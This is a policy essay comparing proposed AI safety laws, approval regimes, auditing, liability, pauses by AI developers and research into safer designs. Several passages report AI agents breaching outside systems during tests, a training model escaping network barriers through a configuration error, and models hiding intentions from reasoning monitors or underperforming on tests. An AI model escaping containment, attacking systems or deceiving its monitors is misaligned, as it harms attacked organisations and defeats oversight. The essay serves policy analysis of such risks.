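Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies, require models to meet government standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Jacobs describes it as a minimum that states could add to (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but note that most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months,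 a long time in this field.

| Law or bill | Main requirement | Approval before release? | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure and a general duty to reduce systemic risk | No | Partly covered, with an exemption for research |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, and following the company's own plan | No | Plans and reports cover internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | No | Much the same as California |
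| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Disclosure, audits and outside assessment | No | Plans and reports cover internal use; emergency orders can stop development too |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval, with testing by independent verifiers | Yes | The approval requirement applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government standards and testing, plus liability | Testing first, and the government can block release | Testing before internal use; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

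### Why release may be too late

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model does not cover harm the model causes before then. That gap matters little for cars, but an AI company can use a new model for its own software and research months before selling it, and may never sell it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They worry that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could help build its successors while outsiders didn't know it existed.

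In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain companies to report incidents and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

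Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the EU and found that most could be read to cover internal use, because "deploy" can mean more than public release. A company would surely argue for the narrower reading, so it would be better for laws to cover internal use explicitly. It is unclear, for example, how far the EU's AI Act applies to a model that a company keeps to itself. The Act gives developers some duties before a model reaches the market, but it also exempts research and testing before that point.

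Some other industries face stricter rules before a product is on sale. Stix and colleagues point to dangerous germs and new pesticides, whose developers must assess risks and restrict access at this stage. The SAFE AI Act would bring AI closer to this by having models tested before internal use. It would also let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into development, and to keep meaningful human oversight. These powers could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on resources would be easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can measure capabilities.

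In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a law that would also start early, requiring risk assessments before training and internal use. It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). The objection is that every check before internal use delays useful research, including safety research. That seems a good reason to exempt weaker models and closely contained tests, but it doesn't justify exempting all internal use.

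### Approving AI models like medicines

A stricter proposal would treat AI models like medicines, requiring each company to show government-appointed experts that its model's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, contrasts drug companies, which must run clinical trials under government rules, with AI companies, which mostly test in private. Hatheway also argues that a government review means little if nothing happens when a model does badly.

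Whether a product can go on sale while a slow regulator is still deciding matters just as much. Under a 1938 law, an American drug maker had to submit evidence of safety but could generally start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking its maker for more evidence. The drug was found to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling any new drug and to show that their drugs worked.

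Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November, is closer to the 1938 rule. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay but gives an understaffed agency little chance to stop a model it doesn't understand.

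Even under full drug-style approval, each company would pass or fail on its own, so the rule would not require the whole field to wait for a safe version. But if nobody knows how to show that very capable models are safe, a strict regulator will refuse every application, and the whole field will have to wait until someone works that out. A lenient regulator will approve models on weak evidence. Anyone who proposes an "FDA for AI" should therefore say what evidence would be enough.

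Weighing benefits against harms also suits medicines better than AI. A patient who takes a drug bears most of its risk and gets most of its benefit, but an AI catastrophe could harm people who never used the model. Suppose a model produces $10 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident that kills 50 people. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the expected harm is only $5 million a year, so the benefits far outweigh it. Yet the risk is 50 times the 1 in 5,000 yearly chance that Britain's HSE treats as the limit for an accident of that size.

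### Risk thresholds and safety cases

A numerical risk threshold would cap the permitted risk from an AI system, whatever its benefits. The idea comes largely from nuclear power, where Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first set out its risk limits. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider such thresholds more principled than limits on model capabilities but harder to evaluate reliably. They suggest using risk thresholds to set capability limits, which companies would then apply.

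For example, suppose society will accept an extra 1 in 5,000 chance a year of a certain terrorist attack, and 20 groups a year would attempt it with a model's help. To stay within that limit, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 100,000. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers could not detect an effect that small. The company would have to test something easier to measure, such as whether the model helps beginners with one difficult step, and use judgment to decide whether the result meets the threshold. A limit for each model also isn't enough, because ten models that each just met it would together add a risk of about 1 in 500 a year.

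Safety cases, which offshore and nuclear operators already write, would require the developer to set out why it believes its model is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Once a model could cause one, the developer could argue that its controls would stop the model or that the model can be trusted to behave well. Each argument needs different evidence. For example, a model's failure on a test supports the first argument only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities and the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

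The most serious objection is that there is no agreed measure of AI safety. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* accepts that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that researchers can't say when they have tested a system enough to call it safe. It argues for licensing private verifiers anyway, because a market for their work would attract money and talent to the problem. Fathom also prefers competing verifiers to a fixed testing method, which would soon be outdated.

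This is a good reason to start building the profession, but its early verdicts might not be reliable. In the meantime, a regulator could at least require precautions that don't depend on a precise estimate of risk, such as protecting models from theft and reporting dangerous incidents.

### Who checks the developers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests run by AI companies or by outsiders those companies have chosen. The White House has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, but these auditors may not be independent of the developers that hire them.

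There is strong evidence on this from India. Factories in the state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The clearinghouse would similarly fund and accredit AI evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would instead have developers hire their own verifiers, although the government would license the verifiers and review their independence each year.

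Auditors also need records to examine. Aviation rules require makers of flight software to document how they developed and tested it, so that officials can trace each requirement through to the finished program. Kierans and colleagues want similar records and outside checks for AI. These would make it much easier to establish whether a company had followed its own procedures, but they would be less useful for explaining why a model behaves as it does, because its behaviour comes from training and not from code written line by line.

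The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, which is closer to nuclear regulation, where the NRC has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. In aviation, by contrast, Boeing's own employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and congressional investigators later criticised the conflicts of interest this created. Government evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict, but they still need enough skill to challenge the company's researchers, most of whom earn far more than civil servants.

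### Liability and insurance

Liability is attractive when tests are poor because it doesn't require the government to know how safe a model is. A revised EU directive makes software developers strictly liable for defective products, although victims still have to prove the defect. It is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026.

The usual problem with liability is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance and extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose one kind of failure causes a thousand small accidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the developer pay for the expected catastrophe in advance. But a court would have to estimate that ratio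 with little evidence, and the catastrophe might come before the small accidents.

The idea of requiring AI developers to carry insurance comes from nuclear power. An insurer would have a financial reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, though it would struggle to set prices without a history of claims. Kierans and colleagues also suggest capping AI companies' liability, as the United States does for nuclear power, in return for the companies accepting federal certification of their safety practices. This could encourage better practices, but they acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the harm itself.

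### Capture by large companies

Critics also worry that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt one directly. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who agreed that the draft was weaker but called it "pretty reasonable" and said other leading developers had done less.

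A company's support doesn't prove that a rule is weak, since OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which demands more than California's. But large companies can afford requirements that would put a small competitor out of business. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could keep new firms out as effectively as a ban. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by requiring only the largest developers to use licensed verifiers, though a small company could also build a dangerous model. Basing the duties on a model's capabilities and paying for some of the testing with public money would protect competition without exempting dangerous models.

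### Developers in other countries

The state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, including foreign companies. Companies that want American or European customers have a strong reason to comply, but the rules are much harder to enforce against companies that don't want those customers or that publish their models for anyone to download. Gottheimer has also proposed keeping downloadable Chinese models off American government devices, but this wouldn't stop anyone else from using them.

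Opponents argue that strict rules would mainly slow down the more careful countries. Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as one reason not to pause development altogether. Supporters reply that a review lasting a month or two does little harm if the careful countries' lead is longer than that, and that some duties help to preserve the lead. Security rules, for example, help protect both safety and the lead, because a rival that can steal a model doesn't need to build its own.

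Still, national rules provide only temporary protection. If foreign developers are six months behind, rules that bind only domestic developers control each new dangerous ability for about six months. Lasting protection would need similar rules in every country that can build such models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the outlines of a consensus are emerging, but countries and American states still disagree about definitions and scope. For instance, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations meets the EU's test for systemic risk but doesn't count as a frontier model under California law.

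## Building safe AI first as a goal of AI safety

Rules that bind only domestic developers stop protecting people once foreign developers catch up, so a more lasting protection, such as an AI system that is safe by design, is appealing. People who want to build safe AI first hope for such a system, but they disagree about who should wait for it. Some want nobody to build superintelligence until scientists know how to do it safely. Others want a careful developer to build it before a careless one does, and others mainly want more money and talent for safer designs. A good argument for one of these goals may not support the others.

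### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for barring everyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The text is a single sentence, with no deadline, regulator or penalty. According to the accompanying explanation, which the blogger TheZvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. The Statement is therefore better judged as a goal than as a draft law.

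*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters of the prohibition who agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

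The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll supports only a weaker claim, because someone who rejects unregulated development may simply want regulation.

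The signatories don't seem to agree on whether anyone could ever meet their condition. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be a power nobody could understand or control. If so, no evidence would be enough to meet the condition. Sweden's governing parties agreed on their 1977 nuclear waste law despite a similar disagreement. Such ambiguity helps build a coalition, but whoever has to apply the condition must then settle the disagreement.

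Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes developers can build it safely. A worldwide prohibition would also need the agreement of Trump and Xi Jinping, who have resisted a milder measure. When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, Trump refused and Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

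Supporters can reply that a pause looks infeasible partly because nobody has seriously tried to negotiate one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan is more complete than the Statement because it covers what to do if China refuses, but a government could easily misjudge how slowly developers can go without losing.

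### Who would show that superintelligence is safe?

The Statement doesn't give anyone the duty to develop the safe version. AI companies are the obvious candidates because they have the money and the chips, and a prohibition would give them a strong motive. Their position would be closer to that of Sweden's reactor owners, who got their permission in about three years, than to that of California's utilities, which are still waiting for the federal government. The signatories could strengthen their proposal by adding a requirement that companies fund the safety research, as Sweden eventually did for waste disposal.

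Deciding what would count as proof is much harder. Suppose "broad scientific consensus" means that nine in ten experts agree. If 15% of experts believe that nobody could ever control something much more intelligent than people, no evidence about a particular design will produce that consensus. A government would probably appoint a panel instead, and its choice of members could decide the result either way.

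If developing a superintelligence were illegal, nobody could test one, so researchers would have to test their methods on weaker systems and argue that the results carry over. A method that works on a weaker model might fail on a stronger one that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The law would also have to limit how capable the test systems could be, at a level high enough for researchers to learn much from the tests but low enough to keep the tests from becoming dangerous.

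A precise definition of superintelligence would help, but the Statement's organisers use two. The explanation published with the Statement refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and the institute's announcement refers to "most". A system that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet only the announcement's definition.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a narrower condition that partly avoids these problems. Developers would agree not to cross shared limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One limit would be on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

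Under this proposal, the companies that want permission would also do the work needed to get it, and they could measure whether they had reached the limit. But someone would still have to define the milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would be useful but weaker than some alternatives. Developers could game it, for instance by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly. The limit also wouldn't count improvements that developers make after initial training.

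### The case for a careful developer getting there first

If no government will impose a condition on everyone, a careful developer has to decide whether to stay out or compete. Several years ago, the blog Astral Codex Ten set out the case for competing. It argued that a team with a clear lead could take its time studying safety and release nothing until it was confident. Safety campaigners who shamed companies would mostly slow down the careful ones, which were the most willing to listen, and give the lead to companies that cared less. The blog compared a careful company building superintelligence in 2040 with a less careful one building it in 2044, but it said the dates were made up and that a much longer delay might be worth having.

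OpenAI's 2018 charter took this reasoning further. In it, the company promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Under that promise, it would not matter which careful team won. But a company can nearly always find a reason why its rival isn't careful enough. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic, which promised to be more careful and became OpenAI's main competitor.

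The argument for building safe AI first assumes that the developer can build a safe system early, that other people can recognise that the system is safe, and that it will reduce the danger from everyone else's systems.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on whether a company can lead in AI development and still be safe. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face in July, and later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Both companies say they take safety very seriously, but the incidents show that good intentions and large safety teams weren't enough to contain the systems they already had. This doesn't prove that a leading company can't be safe.

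Even developers find it hard to tell whether a system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Developers can check a model by reading its written reasoning, but OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model that knows it is being monitored can learn to hide its intentions there. If outsiders can't tell a safe system from one that only looks safe, a careful developer gains little from building a safe one, and its rivals may copy the wrong features.

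### How a safe system could reduce the danger from others

The last premise is the weakest. A safe AI system doesn't automatically reduce the risk from a dangerous one, just as a safe reactor doesn't make the reactor next door any safer.

Suppose nine careless developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, so the total risk is about 8.6% a year. A tenth developer then builds a perfectly safe system. If the others don't change what they do, the total stays at 8.6%. If the new system's example or the protection it provides halves the risk from each of them, the total falls to 4.4%. But if the added competition makes them hurry and raises each one's risk to 1.2%, the total rises to 10.3%. When there are several other developers, the newcomer's effect on them therefore matters more than its own safety.

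Other AI companies might imitate a safer one, which is the main effect Amodei is counting on in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish safety methods that others can adopt, and show that a company can be careful and still succeed. He says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

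There is some evidence that rivals copy a leader's precautions. After Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). But imitation can be shallow. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Rivals also copy whatever makes the leader's models more powerful, and they have a stronger commercial reason to copy that than its precautions.

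The first safe system might instead displace dangerous ones by winning their customers. It would have to be better or cheaper, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the customers. Its developer would also have to stay ahead, but American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Winning customers also wouldn't stop a military or a criminal group that wants AI for something the safe system refuses to do.

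Finally, safe AI might protect people from dangerous systems. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that someone has built carelessly or uses maliciously. For example, safe AI could find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Of the three effects, this one is the most promising for computer security, because a defender can send the same repair to millions of machines. It is less promising for biological weapons, because even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

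A much more powerful AI system could protect people by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous one. But whoever controlled it would have enormous power over everyone, and the public would have no assurance that they would use it well. Being first would also be so valuable that every rival would have a reason to hurry. An agreement between governments to restrict dangerous development would be far more legitimate, and it wouldn't require anyone to win a race.

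Critics say this sort of plan feeds the race. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who worried about AI safety helped start the leading companies, and OpenAI's creation probably set off a race with DeepMind. TheZvi argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

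He also says that a company can set an example from behind, though less powerfully. TheZvi takes this as a reason not to compete for the lead. The point seems strong because a company close behind the leader could still publish its methods and attract good staff while giving its rivals less reason to hurry. The best counterargument is that customers and governments listen most to whoever has the best model, though nobody has measured how much influence a company would lose by coming second.

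### Pauses and reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies slowed down in 2026, which is some evidence about how a careful leader behaves. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links the decision to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

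Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" threshold needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" threshold also needed them during development. The pause was therefore roughly what the company's rules required. OpenAI also extended its monitoring. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

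On September 20, a model in training used a configuration error to get past OpenAI's network barriers and gain limited internet access. The company noticed and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The incident happened after the August improvements, which suggests that those weren't sufficient.

By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. The company also has its strongest models continually try to break out of their test environment. These reviews resemble the staged permission that regulators gave nuclear developers, with the large difference that OpenAI grants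 the permission to itself. Under the 2025 framework, its leaders could reject their safety advisers' recommendations, though a committee of the board oversaw such decisions. The reviews also lack the public hearings that Brennan relied on in the Fermi case.

On November 30, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted this and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are so close together and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

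Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland notes that this is probably a slight underestimate. Such a delay may therefore do a company considerable commercial harm while giving the world hardly any extra time.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that the same wait, if kept up while AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait applies again to each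 new generation of models, so the total delay is longer than a single wait. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day wait that he wants for the whole industry would add only about a third of a year, by Gould and Bostock's calculation. All these figures come from one group's model of a process nobody has observed, so they could easily be wrong. Still, they suggest that the current measures fall far short of waiting for a safe version.

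Outsiders also have trouble checking what the companies do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In October, Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. That makes the delay more believable, since a company can get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors, but it also means the November announcement was less of a new sacrifice than the headlines suggested. Evaluators inside the company could settle such questions if they had enough access and freedom to publish.

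A leading AI developer that slows down may lose less ground than it would in a simple race, because its followers learn from its work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save effort, since they learn from American models and reuse methods that Americans have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back new models for longer before release, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the true gap might not shrink. Limits on American computing power or research would reduce the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. This weakens the claim that careful developers can't slow down without losing their lead, though it applies to rivals that are behind and not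 to one that is already level.

### Research into safer designs

People who treat "safe first" as a research priority need to find a design that works, and its inventors can then publish it for anybody to use. They don't need to win a race or persuade every government to sign a treaty.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) make the most developed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the danger comes mainly from AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and only explains and predicts. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would consider many theories at once and report its uncertainty.

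Weighing more than one theory matters most when Scientist AI acts as a guard for an agent. Suppose the agent proposes an action. The theory that best fits the evidence has a 98% chance of being right, and under it the chance of harm is 0.01%. Another theory has a 2% chance of being right, and under it the chance of harm is 30%. Weighing both gives a chance of harm of about 0.6%. If the limit were 0.1%, a guard that weighed both theories would block the action, while one that used only the best theory would allow it.

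Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build such a system, with about $30 million from donors. The best-known results so far are theoretical. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and several colleagues, derives limits on the probability that an action would cause harm, provided that the true theory is among those the system considers. A real system couldn't go through every possible theory, so it would rely on a neural network to approximate the calculation, and the network could be wrong in the unusual cases that matter. Someone could also easily turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer, so the design protects people only when it is used as intended.

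*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious programme, "guaranteed safe AI", with three components: a mathematical model of the world the AI will affect, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI will satisfy the statement in that world. For an electricity grid, the model would describe power lines and possible faults, and the statement might require the voltage to stay within certain limits. The verifier would try to prove that the AI controlling the grid will keep the voltage within them, or at least that the chance of failure is below some figure. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme on these ideas, directed by Dalrymple.

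Proofs of this kind already work for some ordinary software. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI has since become very good at mathematics, so writing the proofs should be much less of an obstacle. But a proof about the grid is only as reliable as the model of the grid, and a proof about Fermi 1 would have missed the loose zirconium plates unless someone had included them in the model. Andrew Dickson raised this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that nobody can model biology or human society precisely enough to prove that an AI won't cause harm there. The approach is probably best suited to narrow systems in well-understood settings, where it would still be valuable.

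Safe Superintelligence Inc. is both a research programme and one developer's plan to build safe superintelligence before anyone else. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, and they planned to sell nothing until they had built it. They intended to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of capabilities, and hoped that having no products would free them from commercial pressure. Investors provided at least $3 billion.

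By November 2025 the company had released no model and published no safety method that others could assess. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he might change the plan, partly because it could take a long time and partly because he now saw more value in letting people experience powerful AI as it develops. A company that works in private may avoid some of the pressure to rush, but it cannot discover faults through public use of its models, and others cannot copy its precautions.

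### What a safer design may cost

A safe design will probably be less capable, more expensive or slower than a dangerous one, at least at first. Researchers often call this disadvantage the "alignment tax". OpenAI's extra 20% for monitoring is one example, and it seems affordable for a company that spends billions on computing. Scientist AI could be at a much larger disadvantage, because customers increasingly want AI to do work for them and not just answer questions. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will be more useful economically and learn better, because they can choose their own experiments. If that is right, a developer that gives up agents will fall further behind over time.

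Bengio's guard partly addresses this. A company could keep its agent and pay only for the checks, plus whatever it loses when the guard blocks harmless actions. If the agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the guard blocks 1% of them, somebody has to review 100 a day. Whether a company will accept that depends on what its rivals do. A safer substitute that is slightly worse for the user needs a subsidy, a rule against the dangerous version, or enough research to make it competitive, as with solar power and the replacements for CFCs. Rules for every developer and research into safe designs therefore support each other. A government can more easily require a safe design once one exists, and investors have more reason to fund one if they expect it to be required.

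Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, about 2,700 times what LawZero started with. Even if safe designs are possible, there is no particular reason to expect them to be built first when so little of the money is going into them.

### The objection that partial safety makes failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that some safety work may do harm even when it succeeds. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further and may die instead of breaking a few bones.

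They apply the same reasoning to AI, defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If a failure is bound to happen, if failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and if safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful, then we should expect safety measures to make things worse. The conclusion seems absurd, and they present it partly as a puzzle, but they think it is surprisingly hard to say which premise is false.

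Cappelen and colleagues answer the optimistic objection that failure is not certain by arguing that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety takes much finer control than causing damage does. AI could also help with safety, but even if protection matched danger on average, it would sometimes fall short, and each lapse would be worse as the systems grew more powerful.

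Suppose that without a safeguard an early failure will certainly kill 10,000 people, and that with one any failure will come later and kill a million. The safeguard saves lives on average only if it cuts the chance of the later failure below 1%. If the later failure would kill 50,000, it only has to cut the chance below 20%. So the objection that a safeguard can lead to a later, worse failure is strong against a modest safeguard in a field where the possible damage is growing very fast, and much weaker otherwise.

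A second reply is to limit the damage when a system fails. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind can help, but doubt that they could keep up with a very powerful system. They also worry that such protection would encourage developers to take greater risks, as a net might encourage a climber to go higher.

Others reply that we should look beyond the first failure, since people may learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to the next climb, and the one after that. This seems the weakest part of their argument. A climber who falls goes back to the ground, but after an AI accident, developers still have the chips, the methods and most of the models. If they carry on, refusing the safeguard leads to the early failure and may well lead to the later one too. Cappelen and colleagues' argument works only if the early failure stops development,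 or at least slows it a great deal. The Hugging Face attack was far too small to count as a failure by their definition, but it led OpenAI to pause some of its work and tighten its controls, which delayed the company's work by only weeks or months.

The objection also applies much more to safety measures that help developers build more powerful AI, such as a technique that makes a model reliable enough to sell and so pays for a more powerful one. Protecting a model from theft, or refusing to train the next one until the present one is understood, doesn't help in this way. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might support a ban on some kinds of AI research, or restrictions on hardware. It is therefore a better argument against a careful developer that keeps building more powerful models than against a prohibition, which would stop them from being built.

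## Where comparisons between AI and other industries fail

People who argue about AI policy often compare AI to older industries, most of all nuclear technology. They have called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and for an AI Manhattan Project. Critics answer that AI is mostly privately owned software with thousands of uses, so experience with reactors and bombs is a poor guide to it.

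*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works, then excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. The works cover four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Those on safety regulation are fairly new and quite optimistic about borrowing from nuclear power.

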